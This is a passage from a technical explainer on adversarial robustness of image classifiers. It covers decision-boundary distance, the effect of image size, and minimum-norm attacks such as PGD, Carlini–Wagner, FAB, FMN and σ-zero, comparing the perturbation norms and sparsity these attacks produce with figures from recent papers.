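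### Why some inputs are further away than others

If the distance is roughly the margin divided by the gradient norm, two images can differ in distance because their margins differ or because their gradient norms differ. With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 8, the distance is 0.25. Doubling the margin to 4 doubles the distance to 0.5, and so does halving the gradient norm to 4. Doubling both leaves the distance at 0.25, although the network looks more confident.

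In a linear classifier with two classes, every image has the same gradient, so all the spread in distances comes from the margins and the pixel range. In a network the gradient also varies from image to image. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, which gives

Var(log distance) = Var(log margin) + Var(log gradient) − 2 Cov(log margin, log gradient)

where Var is the variance across images and Cov is the covariance. If images with large margins also tend to have steep gradients, the covariance is positive and the distances vary less than the two separate variances would suggest.

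The distance to the boundary depends on how the gradient is spread across the input's coordinates as well as on its size. With a margin of 2, weights of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give the same L-infinity distance as weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, which is 0.25, but the L1 distance is 1 for the first set and 0.5 for the second. Two images can therefore be equally robust in one norm but not in another.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how well the margin alone predicts which images are further from the decision boundary. For 32 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), they used a minimum-norm attack to estimate the L-infinity distance of each of the 10,000 test images. They compared the rankings by distance and by margin using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

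For 30 of the models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. A τ of 0.75 means that in about 87% of image pairs, the image with the larger margin is also further from the boundary. In these models, differences in the gradient rarely reverse the order given by the margins. The other two models had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the distances directly, which may have weakened the link between margin and distance.

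The distances came from an attack, so a poor search could lower τ too. To check for this, the team compared the share of images whose distance exceeded 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so the measured distances were probably close to the true ones for most models.

### The effect of image size

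To isolate the effect of image size, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet can't isolate this effect, because the pictures and classes differ too. The three tasks were recognising 15 kinds of vegetable seed, recognising 30 kinds of food, and identifying which of ten AI image generators had made a picture.

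For each task and size, they took four network designs and prepared each in four ways: with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a program that removes noise from the input. This gave 192 networks. They attacked each one in small gradient steps, stopped at the first misclassification, and recorded the mean squared error that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

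Mean squared error is the square of the root-mean-square change per value. As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the mean squared error for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on the food task and more than 20 on the generator task. The table converts the mean squared errors to changes per value and L2 norms.

| Task | Change per value at 64 pixels | Change per value at 400 pixels | L2 at 64 pixels | L2 at 400 pixels |
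|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generators | 2.2 steps | 0.45 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A step is 1/255 of the pixel range. In all three tasks, the change per value falls as the images get larger, so the paper concludes that larger images are easier to attack by this measure. The L2 norm rises in all three, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Comparing only L2 norms would therefore suggest that the larger images are more robust.

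The seed figures also mix two network designs, because the most robust network at 64 pixels was not the most robust at larger sizes. For a single adversarially trained design, ResNet-50, the mean squared error on that task falls by a factor of 5.6 instead of 15. The generator figure at 400 pixels is an average change of less than half a step, which rounding to whole pixel values may remove.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that, before training, the L2 norm of each score's gradient does not depend on the image size. If the margins did not depend on it either, the linear formula would give a constant L2 distance, and the change per value would fall by a factor of 6.25 between 64 and 400 pixels. In the table, it falls by smaller factors, between 2.4 and 4.8.

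Adversarial training may explain the difference, since almost all the networks in the table had it. When *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, the gradients of trained networks still grew with √d, but stronger adversarial training reduced and eventually eliminated this growth. Without a defence, the effect can be larger than the formula suggests. For the undefended ResNet-50 on the generator task, the change per value fell by a factor of 11, and even the L2 norm fell, from 0.29 to 0.16.

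Another explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose the images of a class were spread evenly over all combinations of pixel values, and a classifier assigned less than half of that space to the class. A theorem that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate then implies that at least 99.3% of those images would either be misclassified already or have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1. This bound is the same for any image size, so the change needed per pixel value would shrink as images grow.

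Real images, however, are not spread evenly. The team estimated that each class's share of the space shrinks at least exponentially as the number of values in an image grows. For these volumes, the theorem gives no guarantee. The larger images were still easier to attack per value, and the team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

### The cost of choosing the wrong class

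A targeted attack must reach a chosen class, which may not be the nearest wrong one. In the earlier example with classes B and C, targeting B instead of C raises the L-infinity distance from 0.15 to 0.25.

Malekzadeh Goradel's team reported ratios of mean squared error for the most robust networks. The table gives the square roots of those ratios, which are the ratios of the L2 norms needed to reach 90% success.

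| Task | All targets, 64 pixels | All targets, 400 pixels | Hardest target, 64 pixels | Hardest target, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Food | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Generators | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A targeted attack needs a perturbation with 1.5 to 2 times the L2 norm of an untargeted one overall, and up to 2.5 times for the hardest class. This ratio falls as image size increases for seeds and food. For generators it first falls and then rises, which the team attributes to numerical fluctuations in extremely small perturbations.

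They also prove that the extra change a targeted attack makes to each value should vanish as images grow. If every class occupies at least a share V of the space, reaching a chosen class adds about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 norm in their bound. For ten classes of equal size this is 0.86, regardless of the number of values in the image. The proof assumes that the images of a class are not too concentrated, which the team's own measurements contradict. On the food task, the gap between the targeted and untargeted L2 norms grew from 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400.

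### Distances in many directions

The minimal perturbation describes only one direction. If the boundary is flat, any direction at right angles to the minimal L2 perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. If the boundary bends, or if other classes are close, small perturbations in many directions may cause an error.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, the team looked for the shortest perturbation in L2 that changed the network's answer, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, stopping at 50. They reached 50 for every image. In a linear classifier with ten classes, a perfect search of this kind could find at most nine, ignoring the limits on pixel values, because the correct class has only nine boundaries with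 other classes. Flat boundaries therefore can't account for most of the perturbations the team found.

The paper reports accuracy at several perturbation lengths for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. These figures can be converted to counts of how many of the 100 images have a boundary within a given L2 distance along the first and the tenth direction.

| L2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
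|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, most images have at least nine other attack directions that are nearly as good as the best one. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in all ten directions. Within a distance of 1, 60 images have a boundary along the first direction but only 19 along the tenth, so an attack on the adversarially trained network has fewer good directions at that distance. These distances, too, are upper bounds.

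The boundary might still be far away between these directions, so the team also sampled 100 random mixtures of them for each image. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they mixed in more directions, although for a few images the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them. They could count only the boundary points within the pixel range, which made up as few as 40% of the samples for the network with ordinary training and 60% for the one with adversarial training.

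They also measured how sharply the boundary curves. It curved both towards and away from the image at every point they examined, and it curved more within the adversarial directions than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, which should make the linear estimate of distance more accurate. A second, larger network design gave similar results, and the type of training affected the results much more than the design did.

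On MNIST, the limits on pixel values interfered with the search far more often. The team found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, probably because most pixels are already close to black or white. When they combined the first six directions for the normally trained network, 90% of the samples reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range.

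## How attacks find small perturbations

Crossing the decision boundary is often easier than keeping the perturbation small. To keep the norm small, an attack needs a rule that moves the perturbed image back towards the original once the label has changed. Projected gradient descent, the most common fixed-budget attack, has no such rule.

### Projected gradient descent at a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent grew out of Goodfellow's one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel value by ε, so its L-infinity norm is always ε. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that it therefore leaves most of the permitted region unexplored. For other norms, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives the perturbation that does most damage to a linear approximation of the loss within an Lp budget:

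δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ) × |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the image, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm of this perturbation is exactly ε, however close the decision boundary is, because a linear loss keeps rising with distance and so is highest at the edge of any budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack that Mądry's team used for adversarial training, repeats a smaller step:

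δ ← Π(δ + α × sign(g))

The step size is α. If a step takes δ outside the permitted region, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point in that region. For an L-infinity budget, Π clips each coordinate of δ to between −ε and ε.

Like the one-step attack, PGD has no mechanism for stopping short of ε. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual loss is highest when the network is fully confident in a wrong label, so it keeps rising after the label has changed. With a step size of ε/4, a pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit in four steps and stays there. One such value among thousands is enough to put the L-infinity norm at ε. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says PGD usually moves along the boundary of the permitted region. When the region contains no input that the network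 misclassifies, Doldo's team found that PGD often ends up jumping between the same two points on its edge.

Software also adds to the pile-up. According to Doldo and colleagues, the PGD implementations in three common libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) always take every step because they do not check during the run whether the model has misclassified the input. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that returns the perturbation with the highest loss, even if a smaller one also worked. This version returns a perturbation even if the label never changed, so anyone who collects norms from PGD has to remove the failures first.

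The other three norms also cluster. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the L2 norm can't exceed 1.74, and most perturbations will come close to that because most values end at the limit. A histogram of these L2 norms would have a narrow peak. Halving the budget would move the peak to about 0.87, even with the same network and images.

We could instead stop PGD at the first error, but the norm would then depend on the step size. Doldo's team attacked an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 4/255 and steps of 1/255, starting from the unaltered image, and the median image was misclassified after three steps. Three steps can change a pixel value by at most 3/255, so stopping there would give a norm below the budget. But a run like this can produce only about four different norms, one for each step that fits into the budget. If the boundary is 1.2 steps away, the attack passes it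 and returns a norm of two steps.

A random starting point removes even this information. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) moves each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε before starting PGD, then takes steps of ε/4. About one value in eight starts within a step of the limit in the direction the attack moves it, so it reaches the limit on the first step. In a 784-pixel image that is roughly 98 values, fewer if black or white pixels block the change. The L-infinity norm is therefore ε from the first step on, even if the label changes immediately. Durgule records the step of the first error separately from the final perturbation.

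Very small steps can instead keep the perturbation from reaching the edge of the budget. Ten steps of 0.001 can't change any value by more than 0.01, so with a budget of 0.03 the norm reflects the number of steps. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) calls it crucial to tune the step size so that the perturbation can reach the edge.

### A penalty on the norm

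The oldest way to pull a perturbation back is to charge for its size. Szegedy's team minimized a weighted sum of the squared L2 norm and a loss, and searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner kept this idea in their 2016 attack but changed the loss. For a target class t, they minimize

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

where f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, cut off at zero. While another class leads, f is positive and pushes the image towards t. Once t leads, f is zero and only the norm is left, so the perturbation shrinks until it is back at the boundary.

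The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each value of the altered image as (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2 and searching over w. Any w gives a valid image, so the attack never has to clip.

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how the weight c determines whether the attack succeeds. Its weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1, with an L2 norm of 4.69, and its margin is 2. For a perturbation of length r in the best direction, the attack's objective up to the boundary is r² + c × (2 − 4.69r), which is smallest at r = 2.35c. With c = 0.1, the search settles at r = 0.23, where the margin is still 0.9, so the attack fails. With c at about 0.18 or higher, it settles on the boundary, at the correct distance of 0.43.

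A larger c does no harm in this linear example, but it does in a network, because the first steps then lower f as fast as possible regardless of the perturbation's length. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 they always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works on each image. In 70% of cases the result was within 5% of what the best c would have given, and in 98% it was within 30%. The search takes a lot of computation. To compare versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c per image with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps in total.

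They also found that cross-entropy, the loss most earlier work had used, works poorly with a fixed weight c. Its average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary, where the norm should count most. Differences between raw scores change much more evenly during the search.

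L0 has no useful gradient, because slightly adjusting a pixel that has already changed doesn't alter the count of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the L2 attack repeatedly, on fewer pixels each time. After each success, they multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f with respect to that pixel to estimate how much it contributed. They restore the pixel that contributed least, exclude it from later runs, and repeat until the L2 attack fails. In the four-pixel example, the contributions to the margin of 2 are 1.45, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, so the attack removes the last two pixels, then the second, and ends with a change of 0.5 to the first. Choosing which pixel to restore by the size of its change alone gave L0 norms 1.5 times as high. The procedure stops when it can't remove another pixel, but a different, smaller set of pixels may also work.

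Penalizing the L-infinity norm directly works badly because the penalty acts only on the largest change, so the search lowers one value while another rises to take its place. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all the changes fit below it. Because of these steps, even a perfect search could end up about 11% above the minimum.

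The attack's κ setting also affects the norm. When κ is above zero, the search continues until the target class leads by κ, which makes the perturbation more likely to work on other networks. Carlini and Wagner raised κ to 40 for this purpose. The resulting norms are intentionally larger than they need to be to fool the original network.

### Projection onto the boundary

DeepFool, also from 2016, does not search for c. It treats the network as linear at the current point, computes the L2 distance to each flat boundary with the formula from the previous section, and steps to the nearest one. If the label is still correct, it repeats the calculation from the new point. For the curved margin 2 − 4t + 1.5t², where t is the distance moved, the steps would reach 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6665, while the true distance is 0.6667. A small overshoot at each step carries the image across the boundary.

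In a real network, the direction also changes from step to step. DeepFool calculates each step only from its current point, so it doesn't correct an early move in a poor direction, and it stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input. Croce and Hein describe it as very fast, but with low-quality results.

Their own attack, FAB (2020), keeps the linear approximation and adds a pull towards the original image. Each iteration has four parts:

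1. Estimate the distance from the current point to every other class, and choose the nearest.
2. Find the closest point on that class's flat boundary within the pixel range, once starting from the current point and once from the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two results, with a slight overshoot. The second result has a weight of α = a/(a + b), where a and b are the distances to the flat boundary from the current point and from the original. A cap, for example 0.1, limits α.
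4. If the network now makes an error, record the perturbation and shorten it by 10%.

The approximation is reliable only near the current point, so the cap on α keeps the search there. The shortening in the last part puts the image back near the boundary, so the next iteration can cross it somewhere closer to the original. After the last iteration, FAB refines its best result with three more forward passes. For example, if the margin is 2 at the original and −0.1 at a perturbation of norm 0.5, a straight line between the two margins crosses zero at norm 0.5 × 2/2.1 = 0.476, and FAB tests that point next.

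FAB works for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the network's scores by a constant does not change its result. It needs the gradient for every class, which makes it slow on tasks with many classes.

### An adaptive radius

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) turned PGD into a minimum-norm attack called FMN. PGD's projection keeps the perturbation within a radius ε. FMN changes this radius at every step, shrinking it if the model misclassifies the perturbed input and expanding it otherwise. An earlier attack, DDN, did the same for L2 only and always rescaled the perturbation to the current radius. FMN shortens the perturbation only if it exceeds the radius, which lets it work for all four measures.

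Let m be the margin at the current altered image, g the gradient of the margin there, and δ* the smallest successful perturbation so far. Each step first sets the radius:

- If the attack has not found any error yet: ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ + m/‖g‖_q
- If it has found one before, but the current image is classified correctly: ε ← ε × (1 + γ)
- If the current image is an error: ε ← min(ε × (1 − γ), ‖δ*‖ₚ)

It then updates the perturbation:

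- Step against the gradient: δ ← δ − α × g/‖g‖₂
- Project onto the current radius: δ ← Π(δ)
- Clip x + δ to the pixel range.

The rule for the time before the first error is the linear estimate of the distance again, so the radius grows quickly towards the boundary. After that, the radius swings around the boundary in shrinking steps. With γ = 0.05, an error at a norm of 0.5 lowers the radius to 0.475. If the attack finds no error there, the radius rises to 0.499. At step k of K, the size of these swings is

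γₖ = γ_K + ½ × (γ₀ − γ_K) × (1 + cos(πk/K))

where γ₀ is the starting value, 0.05 or 0.3 in the team's experiments, and γ_K the final value, 0.0001. The step size α falls along the same curve.

In FMN, the choice of norm affects both the projection and the estimated distance to the boundary. For L2, the projection rescales δ. For L-infinity, it clips each change at ±ε. For L1, it shrinks all the changes by the same amount, stopping at zero. For L0, it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. With enough steps, FMN ends at a local minimum on the boundary.

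A minimum-norm attack isn't necessarily weaker than a fixed-budget attack at the same perturbation limit. On an ImageNet network with 1,000 queries per image, Pintor and colleagues found an error within an L2 norm of 0.15 on 65.8% of images with FMN, a minimum-norm attack, and on 61.7% with PGD, a fixed-budget attack.

### A smooth substitute for L0

FMN's treatment of L0 is crude, because it takes ordinary gradient steps and then cancels all but the largest changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth function that has a gradient:

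L0 ≈ Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.01 only 0.09. A change of 0.032, about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, counts as half. The attack minimizes

max(m, 0) + [1 if the label is correct] + (1/d) × Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)

where m is again the margin and d the number of values in the image. While the label is correct, the margin dominates the gradient. After an error, the first two terms are zero and only the approximate count is left to reduce. The attack therefore switches between the two aims by itself, with no weight like Carlini and Wagner's c to search for.

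Starting from δ = 0, a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3, σ-zero repeats these steps:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the whole sum with respect to δ.
2. Divide g by its largest absolute entry.
3. Update the perturbation and keep the pixels in range: δ ← clip(x + δ − ηg) − x
4. Set δᵢ to zero wherever |δᵢ| < τ.
5. Lower η along a cosine curve.
6. Raise τ by 0.01η if the altered image is an error, and lower it by 0.01η if not.
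7. If the image is an error and δ has fewer nonzero entries than any earlier success, record it.

In the four-pixel example, the first update would lower the pixels by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, if their values could drop that far, and the threshold would then cancel the last two changes.

The threshold is the main reason the attack changes so few values. The 2025 conference version of *σ-zero* reports tests of the algorithm with parts removed. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values. Versions without the threshold changed a median of at least 3,004, because the smooth function makes most changes tiny but never exactly zero.

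The main experiments gave σ-zero 1,000 steps, or 2,000 queries, with the same settings for every network. It found an error on every image for all ten networks in the main comparison. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training for L-infinity, it changed a median of 11 values. The attack counts colour channels separately, so 11 values correspond to between 4 and 11 pixels. The median was 32 on a CIFAR-10 network built to resist L1 attacks, 5 on an ordinary ImageNet network and 23 on the most resistant ImageNet network. All ten medians were lower than those of the rival attacks. On the ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero took 1.2 seconds per image, while the rival that came closest took 232 seconds and needed a misclassified image to start from.

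Cinà and colleagues also ran σ-zero with a fixed cap on the number of changed values, stopping as soon as the number was within the cap. With a cap of 100 on the ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, compared with 95.4% for the best fixed-budget attack.

Nothing in σ-zero keeps the individual changes small. Every change that remains after step 4 is at least as large as the threshold at that moment. For example, if the threshold were still 0.3, a perturbation of 11 values would have an L-infinity norm of at least 0.3 and an L2 norm of at least 0.99.

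### A minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, improves PGD with momentum and an automatic step size but works within a fixed budget. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues converted it into a minimum-norm attack, APGDmin, by keeping Auto-PGD's update and adding the adaptive radius from FMN. The radius starts at the linear estimate of the distance. It shrinks towards the norm of the best perturbation when the attack succeeds and expands when the attack fails. The size of these changes declines along a cosine curve.

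When the radius changes, APGDmin scales the step size in proportion, because steps that suit a large radius are too coarse for a small one. At fixed checkpoints the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far, whereas PGD would continue from its current point. For L1 it moves only some of the values at each step, drops the momentum, and projects exactly onto the set of perturbations within both the radius and the pixel range.

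The team then tested how best to divide queries among attacks. They repeatedly assigned queries to whichever attack brought the combined robustness curve closest to the attack frontier, the smallest norm that any attack in their pool found for each image. With 4,000 queries per image, APGDmin received 3,200 for L-infinity, 2,900 for L1 and 1,600 for L2. APGDmin does not cover L0, where σ-zero received 3,200. FMN received a smaller share for every norm except L2, where it received none, so the newer attacks have not made it redundant.

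### What a returned norm means

Each run of a minimum-norm attack tries to minimize only one of the four norms. In the four-pixel example, the smallest L-infinity perturbation changes every pixel by 0.25, so its L1 norm is 1 and its L0 norm is 4. An attack that minimized L1 could have reached an L1 norm of 0.5, and one that minimized L0 could have changed a single pixel. The norms that an attack didn't minimize can therefore make an image look harder to attack than it is. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack is a partial exception, because its inner search also keeps the L2 norm low over the pixels it can still change.

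The table applies only if the attack succeeded and, for minimum-norm attacks, had enough steps and useful gradients. Even then, a local minimum may be well above the true minimum.

| Attack | Norm it makes small | What that norm means |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | None (limits L-infinity) | The budget |
| PGD, all steps | None (limits one chosen norm) | Capped at the budget and usually equal to it |
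| PGD for L-infinity, stopped at the first error, no random start | None | The number of steps times the step size, up to the budget |
| PGD for L-infinity, stopped at the first error, random start | None | Usually the budget, even after one step |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | L0, L2 or L-infinity, depending on the version | Near a local minimum, if the search for c worked |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ above 0 | The same | Larger than necessary, by an amount that depends on κ |
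| DeepFool | L2 | The first crossing it reached, often well above the minimum |
| FAB | L1, L2 or L-infinity | Near a local minimum |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity | Near a local minimum |
| σ-zero | L0 | The smallest count it found, though a smaller set of values may exist |
| APGDmin | L1, L2 or L-infinity | Near a local minimum |

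## What the four measures show when read together

A minimum-norm attack makes one norm small, and the other three show how the attack distributed the change across the input. For the four-pixel classifier from the previous sections, with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, the best L1 perturbation changed one pixel and the best L-infinity perturbation changed all four equally. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same tendencies in attacks on photographs. L1 attacks concentrate the change in a few values, while L-infinity attacks change values across the image by similar amounts. L2 attacks also change most values, but they change a few much more than the rest.

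A perturbation may therefore be sparse only because someone chose an L1 attack. To find out whether fooling the network requires sparsity, we need a way to measure how concentrated the perturbation is and a way to prevent the attack from concentrating its changes.

### Effective support

Effective support estimates how many values carry the change:

effective support = (L1 norm)² / (L2 norm)²

If s values all change by the same amount c, the L1 norm is sc and the squared L2 norm is sc², so the effective support is s. A change spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an effective support of 3,072. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values equally, so the effective support is 3. Unequal changes give a number between 1 and L0. Doubling a perturbation doesn't change its effective support. For the four-pixel classifier, the best L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations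 have effective supports of 1, 2.9 and 4.

Unlike L0, effective support barely rises when very faint changes are added. Adding 0.0001 to every value around the white pixel, which raised L0 to 3,072, raises effective support only from 3 to 3.6. But adding 0.001, about a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale, raises it to 12.

A second measure of concentration is the share of the total change in the largest 1% of values, or 31 values for a CIFAR-10 image. The table gives both measures for the three perturbations with almost equal L2 norms from the section on the four measures.

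| Perturbation | Effective support | Share of change in the largest 1% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1% |
| All 48 values in a 4 × 4 patch change by 0.25 | 48 | 65% |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 100% |

The L1 and L2 norms are enough to calculate effective support. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli) lists all four norms for a few successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

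| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 3,072 | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 49 |
| HopSkipJump | 3,014 | 8.3 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1,600 |
| PGD | 3,072 | 116.5 | 2.25 | 0.05 | 2,700 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 3,072 | 91.9 | 1.66 | 0.03 | 3,060 |

JSMA is an attack designed to change few pixels, but its L0 here is the maximum, the same as for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the full budget. Their effective supports, however, differ by a factor of about 60.

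### A cap on the largest change

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested how well L1 attacks work when they cannot make large changes to single values. They fixed the L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet, then capped the change to each value at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255. Without a cap, a value can change by up to 1.

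The three attacks used were the L1 version of Auto-PGD, FMN, and SLIDE. SLIDE has a fixed budget and follows only the largest 1% of the gradient's entries by magnitude at each step. After each step, the capped attack shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, and cuts off anything beyond the cap or the pixel range. It uses a short search to find the amount that brings the total within the L1 budget. In its next steps, it can make up for the change lost at one pixel by changing others more.

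The six standard models, which had no adversarial training, gave 18 combinations of attack and model. For each combination, the team found the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18, and the median was 8/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the median peak change fell by 80% and effective support nearly tripled.

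The 97% is partly a result of the selection rule, which excluded anything below 95%, so it is less informative than how tight the caps could be. The rise in effective support is also partly automatic. Because L2² ≤ L1 × L-infinity, effective support is at least L1 divided by L-infinity. An attack that uses its full L1 budget of 4 under a cap of 8/255 must therefore have an effective support of at least 127.5, but its success was not guaranteed.

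The success rates are relative to each attack's own uncapped version, which sometimes performed poorly. Against an ImageNet vision transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped attack could have used any perturbation that satisfies the cap, so its search missed many successful ones. On a different ImageNet model, running Auto-PGD five times instead of once reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2. SLIDE's capped and uncapped versions also used different projection methods, so the cap may not explain the whole difference between them.

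### The same total change in two shapes

A capped attack might have a lower peak only because it used less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian's team recorded the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The table shows the medians for one CIFAR-10 model and one ImageNet model.

| Images and attack | Peak without cap | Peak with cap | Effective support without cap | Effective support with cap |
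|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.285 | 0.126 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet, Auto-PGD | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.154 | 0.031 | 502 | 980 |

The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of these images. Most of them therefore have at least two adversarial perturbations with the same L1 norm, one far more concentrated than the other. The uncapped attack produced the concentrated one, but a more even change would also have caused an error. A perturbation can therefore be sparse because of how the optimiser works, even when sparsity isn't needed to fool the model.

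Clipping the peaks of a finished perturbation works much less well than applying the cap during the search. With a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD succeeded 46.7% of the time with clipping and 92.2% with the cap applied during the search. For FMN the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. FMN's success rate probably fell further because it stops close to the decision boundary, where removing even a little of the perturbation can restore the correct label.

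The four-pixel classifier, with its margin of 2, shows why. Suppose the L1 budget is 0.6 and the cap is 0.4. An uncapped attack lowers the first pixel by at least 0.5. Clipped to 0.4, this change removes only 1.6 of the margin, so the label stays correct. An attack that applies the cap during its search can lower the first pixel by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, which removes the whole margin.

This alternative exists only because the budget is larger than necessary. The smallest L1 perturbation of this classifier has a norm of 0.5, all of which must be in the first pixel. Concentration also seems to matter more in real networks when the budget is smaller. When Shirian's team halved the L1 budget, 10 of the 18 combinations needed a looser cap to keep 95% of their success, and none could keep it with a tighter one. Requiring 99% instead of 95% at the full budget raised the median cap from 8/255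 to 32/255, so the last few successes often depended on larger changes. The study shows that concentration is often unnecessary at ordinary budgets, but the minimal L1 perturbation of an image may still have to be sparse.

### Mixed results after adversarial training

The results for four adversarially trained models were less consistent. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1 attacks, Auto-PGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, while SLIDE needed 64/255. Both attacks needed 64/255 against a model trained on three norms at once. These percentages are based on few successes, because the uncapped attacks fooled the two models on only 8% to 13% of images.

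The other two models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, had been trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Auto-PGD kept less than 95% of its success against both models under every cap. SLIDE, however, did as well against the ImageNet model with a cap of 4/255 as without one. For that model, this counts against one possible explanation of the Auto-PGD results, that training against small changes everywhere had left only concentrated changes effective. From the Auto-PGD results alone, we might have concluded that the ImageNet model could resist any L1 attack that made no large changes.

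Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar dependence on the algorithm when they compared attacks with different values of p. In theory, L1 is associated with the sparsest perturbations, but their sparsity measures peaked at around p = 1.3, largely because the algorithm changed. They used the L1 version of Auto-PGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from p = 1.01 upwards. The norms at p = 1 and p = 1.01 are almost identical, yet Auto-Frank-Wolfe changed fewer pixels for most models. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the L0 results are clear.) Adversarial training made the perturbations from both methods less sparse, and with p close to 1 the attacks had to change almost the whole image. This is more convincing evidence that the model affected the shape of the perturbation, because the attack algorithm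 stayed the same before and after training.

### Patterns left by the search

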